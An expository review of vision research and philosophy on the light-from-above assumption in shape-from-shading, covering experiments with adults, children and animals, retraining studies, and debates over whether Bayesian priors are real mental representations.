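Liu and Todd (2004), in *Perceptual biases in the interpretation of 3D shape from shading*, argue that the preference for a view from above explains most versions of the "crater illusion", in which a photograph of a crater looks like a hill when turned upside down. They show that a textured surface with no smooth shading reverses in the same way. A viewer who expects the lower part of a picture to be nearer, as the ground is when one looks across it, has to see the relief reversed once the picture is turned. Upside-down photographs of landscapes are therefore poor evidence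 for an assumption about light. Discs that face the viewer avoid the problem because they have no overall slant.

Liu and Todd also tested the assumptions in a more realistic scene. Their computer images showed a room about 3 metres on each side, with a bump or a hollow about a metre across in the facing wall. A square lamp lit the room from the ceiling or the floor. Some images had cast shadows, glossy highlights and light reflected between surfaces, and others had none of these. Seven observers, including Liu and Todd, adjusted a curve to match the shape they saw.

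The observers saw 80 per cent of the surfaces as convex. Only about 60 per cent of their answers were consistent with overhead light, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. Four of the seven observers had a strong preference for convexity and none for overhead light, one had the opposite pattern, one had both preferences, and one had neither. With so few observers and such large differences between them, the averages are a poor guide to any individual.

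These images also contained good evidence about the light. The wall was brighter near the lamp, and the cast shadows differed between bumps and hollows. Yet observers were right only 56 per cent of the time, and only 63 per cent with cast shadows. Liu and Todd therefore agree with Morgenstern and colleagues that the light-from-above assumption is weak, but in Liu and Todd's experiment the preference for convexity largely replaced it, and the lighting cues contributed little.

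### Cast shadows and the preference for convexity

People may be able to use a cue to judge the light without using it to judge shape. In *Estimating the Illumination Direction From Three-Dimensional Texture of Brownian Surfaces* (Pont, van Doorn and Koenderink, 2017), observers estimated the direction of light on irregular, rough surfaces. When the images contained mostly shading, observers sometimes chose exactly the opposite direction, as expected from the bump/dent ambiguity. These errors almost disappeared when the images contained cast shadows.

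In *Directional Bias in the Perception of Cast Shadows*, Koizumi, Ito and colleagues (2017) had the same 16 people judge shadows, light and shape. The displays showed a row of five discs with blurred dark patches between them that could be seen as shadows on a wall. The discs were plain grey or shaded from white to black.

In the first task, each display appeared for half a second and participants chose which of the two neighbouring shadows belonged to the central disc. With plain discs in a vertical row, they chose the upper and lower shadows equally often when the upper one was about 3.8 cm from the disc's centre and the lower one about 4.4 cm. At equal distances they would therefore have favoured the lower shadow, where light from above would cast it. Shading that was white at the top strengthened this preference. With plain discs in a horizontal row, participants favoured neither side,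 so there was no sign of the leftward bias.

When participants judged the direction of the light, they combined the shading with the positions of the shadows. For plain grey discs, they showed no clear preference for light from above, even though they had favoured the lower shadow in the first task. Koizumi and colleagues accept that "shadow-below bias" would be a more precise name for what they found.

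In the third task, participants drew the shape they saw. They drew almost all the shaded discs as convex, including those that were white at the bottom, which should look like dents to someone who assumes light from above. The shadows made little difference. Koizumi and colleagues describe the light-from-above assumption as "totally overturned" by the preference for convexity.

The inequality from Stone and colleagues allows for this outcome. If the prior is 0.8 for light from above and 0.9 for bumps, a disc that is white at the bottom has a weight of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 as a bump lit from below and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 as a dent lit from above. The probability of a bump is therefore 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. With this prior for light, any prior for bumps above 0.8 reverses the usual result.

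The display probably contributed. All the discs in each image had the same shading, so viewers could see them all as bumps and still assume a single light. Classic displays mix discs of opposite shading, which cannot all be bumps under a single light, so the assumption that light comes from above can determine which ones look like bumps. Koizumi and colleagues also suggest that the shadows made the discs seem to float in front of the wall, which fits a solid ball better than a hollow. When there were no shadows and the white side was on the right, seven of the 16 participants saw a dent.

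These results suggest that how heavily people weigh the light-from-above assumption depends on what they are judging. *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception* is consistent with this, since people assumed a different direction of light when judging how light or dark a surface was than when judging shape.

### The single light

Evidence in the scene can also override the assumption of a single light. In *Effects of Specular Highlights on Perceived Surface Convexity*, Wendy Adams and James Elder showed people two discs with opposite shading and asked them to judge the shape of one. When neither disc had a glossy highlight, people generally saw one as a bump and the other as a dent, which is consistent with a single light. When one or both had a highlight, people sometimes saw both as bumps, which requires different light on each.

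Highlights suggest a bump because the rim of a hollow can block the light that would produce them. In Adams and Elder's images, either shape could have a highlight, but a slightly deeper hollow lit from slightly further to the side could not. A viewer who is unsure of the depth and the direction of the light therefore has some reason to take a highlight as evidence of a bump. People called a disc convex 64 per cent of the time when only that disc had a highlight, and 46 per cent of the time when only the other disc had one.

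### Whether people work from an assumed light at all

Todd, Egan and Phillips (2014) raise a more basic objection in *Is the Perception of 3D Shape from Shading Based on Assumed Reflectance*. If a surface has the same reflectance everywhere and the light is uniform, any two patches that face the same way must have the same brightness. A visual system that assumed these conditions could never see two patches of different brightness as facing the same way.

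Todd and colleagues tested this with three kinds of image. In the first, a matte surface was lit uniformly, so brightness depended only on which way a patch faced. In the second, they coloured the surface with an even gradient, so brightness depended only on where a patch was. In the third, a matte surface was lit unevenly, so brightness depended on both. Observers adjusted a small gauge to show the surface's orientation at a set of points, which included 60 pairs whose two points had the same true orientation.

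Observers perceived the three kinds of image very similarly, and patches that appeared to face the same way could differ greatly in brightness. Todd and colleagues conclude that people cannot be computing shape by combining any plausible reflectance with any uniform lighting.

Later work from the same group shows that the direction of light can have little effect on perceived shape. In *The Effects of Illumination Direction on the Perception of 3D Shape*, Nartker (2016) moved a light from 60 degrees on one side of a surface to 60 degrees on the other. Six observers marked the nearest and farthest points along lines across the image. The nearest points shifted towards the light by only about 10 pixels in an image 1,200 pixels wide, although the pattern of brightness changed greatly. This stable perception was not always accurate, as observers also consistently marked raised edges that did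 not exist.

Norman and Todd (2025), in *Qualitative shape from shading*, propose that people perceive an arrangement of bumps, dimples, ridges and valleys instead of the slope at every point. Their observers marked the edges of bumps and the lines of ridges and valleys in much the same places when the lighting changed. These places matched the surface's curvature more closely than they matched the brightest and darkest parts of the image. Norman and Todd say nobody has yet determined what visual information makes this possible.

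A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that these experiments rule out an assumption of uniform light, but a prior can also cover uneven light. Adams and Elder's model already does this in a simple way by allowing each object its own light. They say an ideal observer would consider all the complicated lighting arrangements that could have produced the image, although they could not build this into their model. Such an observer could see patches of different brightness as facing the same way.

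The objection and the light-from-above assumption also concern partly different things. The assumption helps a viewer choose between a shape and its depth-reversed version, whereas Todd and colleagues measured the orientation of many points on a surface. James Todd also found a modest preference for overhead light in his work with Liu. People could therefore favour light from above when the relief is ambiguous, yet not use an assumed light to calculate every slope.

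A Bayesian model that allows any pattern of light can explain almost any perceived shape, unless it also specifies how probable each pattern is. Adams and Elder did not know how often the rim of a hollow would block a highlight, so they estimated the probability, 0.38, from their observers' answers. They note that measurements of real scenes could test this figure. Until researchers have such measurements, a good fit to people's answers is limited evidence that the model is right. A good fit also doesn't show whether anything in the brain corresponds to a stored prior.

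### When a weak assumption matters

A weak assumption has the most influence when a scene contains little other evidence. In the worked example, all three priors favour a bump when there is no lighting cue. If the light is actually below, a viewer who chooses the more probable shape will make the same mistake with any of them. When the cue is 20 times as likely under light from below as under light from above, all three priors favour a dent, though the strongest does so only narrowly.

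A stronger assumption is sometimes better because it can prevent errors when a cue is misleading. Suppose the light is above, but a shiny floor reflects it onto the wall and produces the glow that usually indicates light from below. A viewer with a prior of 0.8 for light from above would wrongly see a dent, while a viewer with a prior of 0.95 would correctly see a bump. The best weight for the assumption therefore depends on how often the available cues are right.

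Adams and Elder found that a cue's influence varies with the assumption. Adding a highlight made little difference when a disc was bright at the top, because people already saw a bump. The highlight had its largest effect when the shading ran from side to side, so an assumption of overhead light favoured neither a bump nor a hollow.

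## Whether the assumption is inborn, learned or adjustable

Light comes from above in nearly every place where animals with eyes have lived, so evolution could have made this assumption inborn. Children could also learn it from seeing objects lit mostly from overhead every day.

Calling the assumption "built in" can mean any of three things. An inborn assumption is present before the animal has had any experience that could teach it. An early-fixed assumption comes from experience in infancy or childhood and does not change afterwards. A revisable assumption is stable in ordinary life, wherever it came from, but changes when experience contradicts it. An assumption can be both inborn and revisable, since a baby could start out assuming that light comes from above and adjust that assumption later.

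To show that the assumption that light comes from above is inborn, researchers would have to raise animals with light from below and find that they still respond to shading as if it came from above. If that upbringing changed the response but the same exposure in adulthood did not, the assumption would be one that early experience shapes and later experience does not change. The assumption is adjustable if adults raised under ordinary lighting change their judgements after training and keep the change once the training stops. The age at which children first show the assumption is weaker evidence than it seems, because some inborn traits, such as adult teeth, appear late.

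### Chicks reared with light from below

The most direct evidence comes from chickens, since children can't be raised in rooms lit from below, and the findings conflict. In 1950 Eckhard Hess reported that chicks reared with light from below came to prefer pictures of grain lit from below. Stone (2011), in *Footprints Sticking Out of the Sand (Part II)*, writes that the exposure lasted from birth to seven weeks and treats the result as some indication that upbringing matters. But in 1970 Wayne Hershberger reported that ten chickens reared in light from below still responded to shading as if light came from above.

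Hess measured which picture a chick preferred, and a chick could develop the preference he found without assuming anything about light. In a cage lit from below, grain is brighter on its lower side, so a chick that has eaten such grain for weeks may peck at the picture that looks most like its food, whatever depth it sees there. Hershberger's experiment is closer to the question because it tested whether his birds could use shading to tell convex from concave surfaces.

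If this explanation is right, the two results are compatible, because the upbringing could have changed what looked like food without changing the assumption about light. But ten birds is a small sample, and the two rearing environments may have differed in how thoroughly they excluded light from above. Stone leaves the conflict open and cites no replication of either experiment when discussing the chicks. *Effectiveness of shading and linear perspective cues in eliciting three-dimensional perception* (Broseghini, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2025) cites only Hershberger on this point and describes the bias in chicks as probably innate. Giving both tasks to the same birds would test the explanation directly.

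Hershberger's result is the best evidence that any animal has the assumption from birth, but it may not apply to people. A chick must find its own food almost as soon as it hatches, while a human baby has months to learn.

### Other animals

Many species can perceive depth from shading. Broseghini and colleagues review evidence that pigeons can use shading to distinguish convex from concave surfaces and that chimpanzees perceive depth from it at 10 months. Cuttlefish adjust the shading of their body pattern when they rest on a background of shaded circles, much as they do on real hemispheres. These abilities do not show whether an animal assumes a particular direction of light, or which direction it assumes.

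The assumed direction of light may differ between species. In 1998 Masaki Tomonaga reported that chimpanzees found an odd disc faster when the shading ran from side to side than when it ran up and down, the reverse of the human pattern. This could mean that chimpanzees assume light comes from the side, which would be surprising because they, like people, live with light from above. It could also mean that they process shading differently. Even in humans, search times are only an indirect measure of the assumed light direction.

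Broseghini and colleagues (2025) tested 120 dogs in four groups of 30. Each dog watched a ball roll towards a real hole and fall in, and on another trial watched it roll over a photograph of a hole. A dog that mistook the photograph for a real hole should be surprised when the ball crossed it and look longer at the far end of the board. With faint shading as the only depth cue, the dogs looked for about as long in both cases. With strong shading, they looked for an average of 8.5 seconds after the ball crossed the photograph and 6.4 seconds after it fell into the real hole.

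Dogs can see depth from shading alone if it is strong enough. The experiment did not test whether dogs assume that light comes from a particular direction. In the strong-shading version, a spotlight stood to one side of the apparatus, and Broseghini and colleagues suggest that a clearly visible light source may have helped the dogs interpret the shading.

### Infants and children

In 1985 Granrud, Yonas and Opland tested whether infants assume that light comes from above by recording which of two shaded shapes they reached for. Seven-month-olds reached for the shape that would be a bump under overhead light 63 per cent of the time. Five-month-olds gave no evidence of the assumption.

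Stone and Pascalis (2010), in *Footprints Sticking Out of the Sand (Part I)*, argue that the 63 per cent preference is probably too high. It comes from 24 infants, after the researchers excluded 14 others for not cooperating. It also leaves out trials in which an infant reached for both shapes, and the two may have looked alike in those trials. If these made up one trial in five, counting them as split evenly between the shapes would lower the preference to about 60 per cent.

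Other infant studies give a similar age for seeing depth. Stone describes work by Tsuruhara and colleagues in which infants of 6 to 7 months, but not those of 4 to 5 months, transferred what they had learned about depth from shading to texture or from texture to shading. Broseghini and colleagues cite a study in which four-month-olds could already use shading to detect shapes. Babies may notice differences in shading before they use them to work out depth, which would reconcile these findings.

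Stone and Pascalis tested the assumption in 171 children aged 4.6 to 10.8 years. Each child saw five naturalistic pictures, such as a footprint, and five embossed symbols, such as a square. Each image appeared both upright and upside down, for two seconds at a time, and the child said whether the shape went in or out. The table uses the averages Stone later published for each age group.

| Average age | Number of children | Answers consistent with light from above |
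|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 16 | 57.2% |
| 5.5 | 32 | 58.9% |
| 6.5 | 39 | 68.6% |
| 7.4 | 29 | 72.2% |
| 8.4 | 21 | 74.5% |
| 9.8 | 12 | 78.3% |
| 10.4 | 22 | 80.2% |

The youngest group did not do reliably better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Scores rose by about 4 percentage points per year of age for both pictures and symbols. An earlier study by Yonas, Kuskowski and Sternfels found a similar trend between the ages of 3 and 8 with a single dome-like image. However, Stone and Pascalis point out that the experimenters may have praised children for correct answers. Praise could have taught them to pick the image with the brighter top, whatever shape they saw.

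Stone then used the children's answers to estimate each child's prior for light from above, where 0.5 means no preference. The average was 0.70 for pictures and 0.63 for symbols, and it rose by about 0.035 a year. Extending the trend backwards gives a prior of 0.5 at 1.6 years for pictures and 3.6 years for symbols, but these ages are unreliable because the youngest child tested was over four. On the trend for pictures, seven-month-olds would slightly favour light from below, contrary to what Granrud and colleagues found. Stone accepts that the change may not be linear below the age of four.

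He also suggests why pictures and symbols might produce different priors. If some shapes tend to occur under particular lighting, an experiment that uses only those shapes measures the lighting expected for them, not for scenes in general. A broader range of images should bring the estimate closer to a general prior, so on this view the estimate from pictures is better.

The rise with age could have causes other than a stronger assumption. Stone's model treats all children as equally consistent in their answers, so if older children make fewer careless errors, the model would wrongly count that as a stronger assumption. Older children might also be better at using the real light in the test room, which came from overhead. A study by Thomas and colleagues makes the room-light explanation less likely. They tested 51 children with lamps at eye level, and Stone calculates from their results that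 answers consistent with overhead light rose by 4.6 percentage points a year, close to the 4.2 in his own data.

Thomas and colleagues interpret the early years differently, as a period when a preference for convex shapes still outweighs the assumption about light. Stone estimated that this preference is close to neutral at every age.

Stone and Pascalis conclude that people have no strong inborn assumption that light comes from above, even though light has rarely come from below in the 540 million years since eyes evolved. The near-chance answers of the youngest children support this, but they do not exclude a weak inborn preference, which Stone and Pascalis allow for, or show that experience causes the increase with age. Stone and Pascalis think a purely inborn timetable is unlikely, but Stone says the experiment cannot separate learning from maturation. Comparing children of the same age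 who grew up under different lighting would be more informative.

### Contradicting sight with touch

Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004), in *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior*, found that the assumption can still change in adults, even after decades of overhead light. Their conference abstract, *Re-learning the light source prior* (2004), describes the method. Observers first judged with one eye whether discs were bumps or dents, which showed the direction each person assumed the light came from. During training, they could also "touch" the discs, and the shapes they felt were consistent with a light 30 degrees to one side of that direction.

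Suppose a person assumes that light comes from directly above and has no preference for bumps or dents. A disc looks like a bump to this person when its bright edge is within 90 degrees of the top. If the training moves the light 30 degrees to the right, discs feel like bumps when the bright edge lies anywhere from 60 degrees left of the top to 120 degrees right of it. Touch and sight therefore agree for most discs. They conflict in two places:

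| Position of the bright edge | What the person sees | What the person feels |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 degrees left of the top | Bump | Dent |
| 90 to 120 degrees right of the top | Dent | Bump |

After training, the observers judged the discs by sight alone. Their answers implied that they now assumed a different direction of light, which Adams and colleagues call "slightly shifted". So a few sessions of touch moved the assumption only part of the way to the trained direction.

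Adams and colleagues also tested whether the training had changed how observers saw the discs or had only taught them a new rule for naming them. Before and after the same training, people judged the lightness of a surface in a picture resembling a Mach card, a folded card that can look like either a roof or an open corner. This judgement depends on where the light seems to come from, because a surface that faces the light receives more of it, so the visual system has to attribute a given brightness to darker paint. The training shifted these judgements too, although nobody had touched the card or received any feedback about lightness, and a new rule for naming discs would not explain that shift.

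The transfer does not prove that people use one assumption for judging both shape and lightness. *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception* reports two experiments, one with 20 Japanese speakers and one with 20 people in Milan who spoke European languages. For judgements of shape, the assumed light was 22.0 degrees left of vertical in the first group and 15.0 degrees left in the second. For lightness, it was within 1.5 degrees of vertical in both groups. Among the Japanese speakers, a person's assumed light direction in one task did not predict their direction in the other (correlation 0.05).

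An experiment with only 20 people can easily miss a moderate correlation, and Wendy Adams had earlier found positive correlations between tasks. However, she used a different lightness task, in which people judged whether a difference in brightness came from the light or from the paint. If people hold separate assumptions for shape and lightness, the 2004 training must have changed both.

### A change in shape judgements but not in search

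Champion and Adams (2007), in *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior*, repeated this kind of training and had observers judge shapes and do a visual search task before and after it. People usually search more efficiently when shading runs up and down, which researchers attribute to the assumption about light. They also search more efficiently when the surrounding discs look like bumps than when they look like dents, which researchers attribute to the preference for convexity.

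The training changed the light that observers assumed when they judged shape, but not the light implied by their searches. The advantage of searching among bumps shrank, however, and Champion and Adams conclude that experience can alter the preference for convexity at an early stage of processing, before attention.

The training changed the preference for convexity, so it must have been able to influence search. This makes it harder to explain the missing effect by saying that touch affects only slow, deliberate judgements. People may have one assumption about light for judging shape and another for search. Adams's experiment with tilted heads supports that idea, since gravity influenced shape judgements but not search. The missing effect could also mean that search is too insensitive to reveal a small shift in the assumed light, or that the search assumption needs longer training.

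### What makes people revise the assumption

Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010), in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, tested what kind of evidence produces the change. Observers saw four shaded discs in a mirror while a device pushed back against one finger, so they felt a bump or a dent where they saw each disc. They explored the discs for at least 7 seconds. One disc then reappeared alone, and the observer judged its shape by sight before touching it.

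A training block had 112 of these trials and used 24 directions of shading. Directions on which touch and sight agreed came up four times each, and directions on which they conflicted came up eight times each. These counts imply that four of the 24 directions conflicted, so 32 of the 112 trials contradicted what the observer would normally see. The first day's session lasted three hours and contained four training blocks of 20 to 30 minutes, with tests by sight alone in between.

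One group of 11 people saw only the shading and learned the shape through touch. Their assumed light direction shifted reliably on the first day and moved further on the second. Another 11 people had the same touch feedback, but the picture also gave each eye a slightly different view, so its true depth was visible from the start. This group learned much less despite having more information, and showed no reliable shift on the first day.

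Adams and colleagues suggest that the second group learned little because its members never made a mistake. The difference between their two eyes' views showed them the correct shape immediately, so touching the disc did not contradict what they had seen. People in the touch-only group often saw a dent and then felt a bump, which Adams and colleagues call the "oops" factor.

The touch-only group had also experienced a conflict between two senses, which could have caused their learning instead. To test this, Adams and colleagues studied ten new people without using touch. They followed a green dot as it moved across the discs, and a disc gained visible depth only while the dot was on it. The dot retraced the recorded finger movements of someone in the touch-only group, so the evidence arrived with the same timing. The new group learned as much as those who had used touch. A correction through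 vision alone can therefore change the assumption, provided it comes after the person has seen the wrong shape.

This finding may help explain how the assumption persists in daily life, where many cues to shape are available at once. If other cues determine the perceived shape before the assumption can cause an error, nothing prompts the visual system to revise the assumption.

### How long the change lasts

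Fourteen people from the two touch groups trained for a second day and took several more tests over the following week. The shift was still present days after training, even though they had returned to surroundings where the light presumably came mostly from above. An assumption fixed early in life could not change like this, so the evidence suggests that the assumption people use to judge shape can be revised. The experiments do not show whether it was inborn or learned.

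Adams and colleagues think the change lasted because it was tied to the laboratory, and that observers kept their old assumption for ordinary life and used the new one when they returned to the experiment. Wendy Adams, who was also an observer, found that her own learning carried over to other laboratory equipment with different image sizes and viewing distances, so the context cannot be as narrow as one display. But the researchers did not test anyone's assumption outside the laboratory. Alternatively, the "oops" account suggests that the change lasted because a slightly shifted assumption causes so few errors in everyday scenes that there is little to reverse it.

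Meng and Zaidi (2011), in *Visual Effects of Haptic Feedback Are Large but Local*, found that touching a surface could greatly change the shape people saw, but only temporarily and near the place they touched. They doubt that this revised any standing assumption, and suggest that people gave more weight to touch while it was the more reliable source. Their surfaces showed depth through texture, not shading, so the result does not contradict the longer-lasting shifts in assumed light. It does show why researchers need to retest people after the feedback stops.

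### A second assumption for a new context

*Learning different light prior distributions for different contexts* (Kerrigan and Adams, 2013) provides more direct evidence that people can keep two assumptions. The experiment used the colour of the light to mark the context. Over a few hours of training with touch, observers learned that red light came from roughly overhead, as they had assumed before, and that green light came from a direction shifted by 10 degrees. Afterwards, they judged the same kind of shading differently depending on the colour. If the training had replaced the old assumption with a new one, the colour would have made no difference.

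Observers learned more when red and green trials were mixed together than when they were in separate blocks. In a mixed series, the colour is the only cue that the light has moved. In separate blocks, observers could do well by gradually adjusting one assumption and ignoring the colour, which may be why they learned less.

People can also learn about the light in a particular scene without touch, and much faster. In *Learning to Use Illumination Gradients as an Unambiguous Cue*, Harding, Harris and Bloj (2012) showed people realistic images of a folded coloured card through a small tube that hid the card's edges. The shading ran mainly from side to side, so assuming overhead light was little help. Four people given only spoken instructions could not reliably tell whether the fold pointed towards them or away. Six others first watched a short video showing the card's outline together with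 its shading, and four of them could then tell which way the fold pointed.

To check whether these people had merely memorised which shading went with which shape, Harding and colleagues showed another four people a video in which the outlines and the shading indicated opposite shapes. Memory alone would have led this group to reverse its answers, but three of the four judged the shapes correctly. Harding and colleagues conclude that most viewers had used the video to form assumptions about the light and the surface. It isn't clear how viewers learned the right assumptions from contradictory cues, and the result needs repeating because the groups had only four to six people.

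## Whether the assumption is a stored belief or a way of processing

A shaded disc looks like a bump or a dent even to someone who knows it is flat ink on paper. The light-from-above assumption is therefore unlike an ordinary belief, such as the belief that the library shuts at six, which a person drops on reading that it shuts at five. If the person does not believe the assumption in this way, "the visual system assumes that light comes from above" could mean that the system contains a state that represents where light usually comes from, and uses it like a premise in an argument. It could also mean only that the system responds to shading in a way that suits a world lit from above.

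Two imaginary devices illustrate the difference. Each takes in a shaded disc and reports a bump or a dent. The first, a calculator, stores one number, the direction of the light, and reports a bump when the disc's bright edge is less than 90 degrees from that direction. The second, a look-up table, has 24 entries, one for every 15 degrees of shading, and each entry contains only the word "bump" or "dent". An engineer can fill in the table so that both devices give the same answers for all 24 discs, which makes them impossible to tell apart by their answers alone. To move the assumed light direction 30 degrees to the right, the engineer changes one number in the calculator but has to rewrite four entries in the table.

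### Inference and natural constraints

In the third volume of his *Treatise on Physiological Optics* (1867), the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz gave the classic version of the view that perception is inference. He held that people see whatever objects would normally stimulate the nerves in the same way. If you close your eyes and press the outer corner of one eyelid, a glow appears towards your nose, because light from that side normally stimulates the part of the retina you are pressing. Helmholtz compared this to reasoning from past cases, except that the perceiver is unaware of the reasoning and still sees the glow despite knowing that a finger causes it. On his account, a viewer sees shading that is bright at the top as a bump because such shading has usually come from bumps lit from above.

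Bayesian models express Helmholtz's idea mathematically, with a prior in place of the past cases. The philosopher Michael Rescorla, who defends these models, stresses in the 3:16 interview *Bayesian Models* that the perceptual system, not the perceiver, carries out the inference.

David Marr's *Vision* (1982) treats assumptions about the world as constraints on visual processing. To work out depth, the visual system matches points in the left eye's image with points in the right eye's image. Many matches are possible, but two facts about the world rule most of them out. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, and surfaces are mostly smooth, so neighbouring points usually lie at similar depths. A computation that relies on these constraints gives correct answers only where they hold. In a program Marr wrote with Tomaso Poggio, units that stood for rival matches suppressed each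 other, and units for neighbouring points at the same depth supported each other. No unit stood for the rule that surfaces are smooth, which was present only in the pattern of connections.

Tyler Burge makes this distinction explicit in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). He uses "formation principles" for the regular ways a perceptual system gets from sensory stimulation to a perception. The system's processing conforms to these principles, but the system does not represent or consult them, much as a falling stone conforms to the law of gravity without containing a statement of it. Burge does think that perceptions represent things. On his account, a viewer's visual state represents a bump, accurately or inaccurately, while "light comes from above" is a psychologist's description of how the system arrived at that state.

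### Perception without inference

James Gibson denied that perception needs inference. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), he argued that the light reaching a moving observer in natural surroundings contains enough information to specify the surfaces there. The texture of the ground, for instance, looks finer with distance, and the pattern flows past in a regular way as the observer walks. The brain has to pick up this information but doesn't have to add any. On this view, a disc on a blank page is a poor guide to ordinary vision because the experimenter has removed almost everything the visual system normally uses.

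Gibson's argument somewhat weakens conclusions drawn only from experiments with discs. But observers may not use the information available to them. Langer and Bülthoff's observers could have used outlines, shadows and perspective to tell bulging surfaces from hollow ones, yet they still did much better on the bulging surfaces. A follower of Gibson could answer that the observers were looking at still pictures and would have done better if they had been free to walk around.

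Nico Orlandi has updated Gibson's approach. *The Innocent Eye* (2014) argues that the world looks as it does simply because of how the world is, and that vision, situated in a structured environment, does not have to infer anything. *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception* applies this to the shaded disc. The usual Bayesian explanation starts with two hypotheses, a bump lit from above and a dent lit from below, and uses the prior to choose between them. Orlandi replies that if the image fits an unlimited number of scenes, something must first have reduced them to two. An assumption about overhead light is too general to do that, since it favours no particular kind of object. Orlandi concludes that the image must do it, because in our world such images usually come from bumps or dents. And if the image can reduce the hypotheses to two, Orlandi sees no reason why it could not reduce them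 to one.

A bump lit from above and a dent lit from below produce the same image, so the image alone cannot show which one is present. Bumps lit from above may be the more common cause, but this can affect what people see only if their visual system has somehow come to reflect it. The 2004 retraining experiment supports this, since people saw the same discs differently after a few sessions of training by touch. Neither the discs nor the lighting in the world outside had changed, so the change must have been in the observers.

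Orlandi can accept that the observer changed, but argues separately that the change does not involve a representation. Here a representation is an internal state that can be wrong, guides what an organism does, and can stand in for something absent. The map in a satellite navigation device meets these conditions, because a driver follows it instead of the streets and it may be out of date. A detector only responds to what is there, as some immune cells respond to damaged skin. Orlandi classes priors as mere biases in how the visual system gets from one state to the next. Good predictions from a Bayesian model do not show otherwise, because researchers have also built such models of retinal cells in salamanders and rabbits, and those cells presumably do not reason. *Literal Perceptual Inference*, which defends Helmholtz's view, disputes this argument.

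The look-up table has a bias in Orlandi's sense, since it favours bumps for discs that are bright at the top but contains nothing about light. The calculator contains a number that stands for the direction of the light. This number can be wrong, and it affects every answer. To find out which system human vision resembles, researchers need to see what happens when the assumption changes.

### The argument from retraining

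Rescorla bases an argument on such changes in *Bayesian Models of the Mind*. He is a realist about priors, meaning that he thinks successful Bayesian models describe, at least approximately, states that exist in the mind and help to cause what people see. His opponents, called instrumentalists, regard the models as useful devices for predicting answers. His argument has four steps:

1. People's responses to the same input change quickly when their surroundings change. Shape and lightness judgements shift after training with a new light direction, and arm movements shift when an experimenter displaces the apparent position of the finger.
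2. If the mind contains priors that adjust to what it encounters, these are the changes one would expect.
3. Instrumentalists can record the changes, but have no principled reason to expect these changes and not others.
4. The existence of priors is therefore the best available explanation.

Adams and colleagues gave feedback only about shape, and judgements of lightness shifted too. Rescorla lists this result as one example among several, but it also supports a more specific argument. If both judgements depend on a single prior for the direction of light, changing it for one changes it for the other. Suppose the calculator's stored number also fed a second program that estimated how dark a surface's paint was. Changing the number would change both outputs, whereas rewriting four entries in the look-up table would not affect the second program.

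The philosopher Ned Block objects that whatever lets a system imitate the effects of a prior might also let it imitate the effects of a change in the prior. His example of imitation comes from an experiment in which Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh divided each pea plant's roots between two pots with the same average level of nutrients, constant in one and variable in the other. When the average was high, the plants grew more roots in the constant pot, and when it was low, they grew more in the variable one. A sensible gambler would also avoid risk when the safe option is good enough and take risks when it is not, but the plants have no nervous system in which to represent probabilities.

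Rescorla replies that the pea plants show only sensitivity to averages and variation, which a simple machine can also have. Nobody has proposed a specific prior for a pea plant or used one to predict anything else about its growth. By contrast, models of motion perception explain a range of illusions with a single prior that favours slow speeds. He accepts that a system without priors could behave like one with them, but says this is a weak objection until instrumentalists produce a detailed rival model. One reviewer of *Inference and Consciousness*, which includes an essay by Rescorla, agrees that Bayesian theories fit an impressive range of visual data but thinks Rescorla overstates their advantage.

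Rescorla considers a rival explanation based on reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its responses to obtain more reward. This process can produce something that imitates Bayesian inference, and new rewards could make it imitate a different prior. He answers that people often adapt without feedback. In his example, people walking through a virtual environment received almost no feedback on their distance estimates, yet their estimates still moved towards the average of the distances they had encountered.

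That answer does not apply to the light-from-above assumption. The observers in the touch experiments received feedback on every training trial, and they learned more when it showed that they had been wrong. A system that only corrected its wrong answers would also change its shape judgements under those conditions. It could less easily produce the shift in lightness judgements, because the observers received no feedback about lightness. The realist case for a prior about light therefore depends heavily on whether different judgements rely on the same prior.

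### Whether different judgements share a prior

In *A common light-prior for visual search, shape, and reflectance judgments* (2007), Wendy Adams tested whether different visual tasks rely on the same assumption about light direction. The same people searched for the odd one out among shaded items, judged shapes, and decided which of two three-sided objects had the same paint on every side. Adams calculated each person's assumed light direction separately for each task. People whose assumed light was further left in one task tended to have it further left in the others, as one would expect if all three tasks used the same prior.

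Yuki Kobayashi and colleagues disagree in *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception*. They argue that the objects in Adams's paint task showed clear signs of where the light was, and that viewers could have seen some of them as hollow. All three tasks may therefore have involved working out shape from shading, which would explain the correlations even if judgements of lightness normally use a separate prior.

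In one lightness task, people saw two copies of the same grey panel, one of them upside down, and judged which looked darker. The panels contained no information about the light, but people tended to choose the one that seemed to face upwards, as expected if they assumed the light came from overhead.

In both experiments, people on average assumed that light came from the left when judging shape but not when judging lightness. This is good evidence against a single stored direction that both judgements use unaltered. The evidence from individuals is weaker. In the second experiment, the correlation between a person's two assumed directions was 0.33. With 20 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.67, which is compatible with no relation or a fairly strong one. People also differed much less in the lightness task, which makes a correlation harder to detect. The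 published test statistics imply a standard deviation of 8 or 9 degrees for lightness, against about 17 and 23 degrees for shape in the two experiments. The data would also fit a shared prior that is shifted to the left by something specific to shape judgements.

Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the 2004 result is compatible with separate priors because touch could have shifted both. They add that the lightness task in that experiment used convex objects, so it may have depended partly on perceived shape. They also speculate, without direct evidence, that the prior for shape might need frequent updating because a runner who mistakes a bump for a dip could fall, while errors about lightness are seldom dangerous, so the default of overhead light is good enough.

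Champion and Adams's results are also hard to explain with a single shared prior, because training changed the light direction people assumed when judging shape, but not in visual search. Adams had found that individuals' assumed light directions in the two tasks were correlated. Two separate priors learned from the same surroundings would be correlated but could change independently, so her correlations do not require a shared prior.

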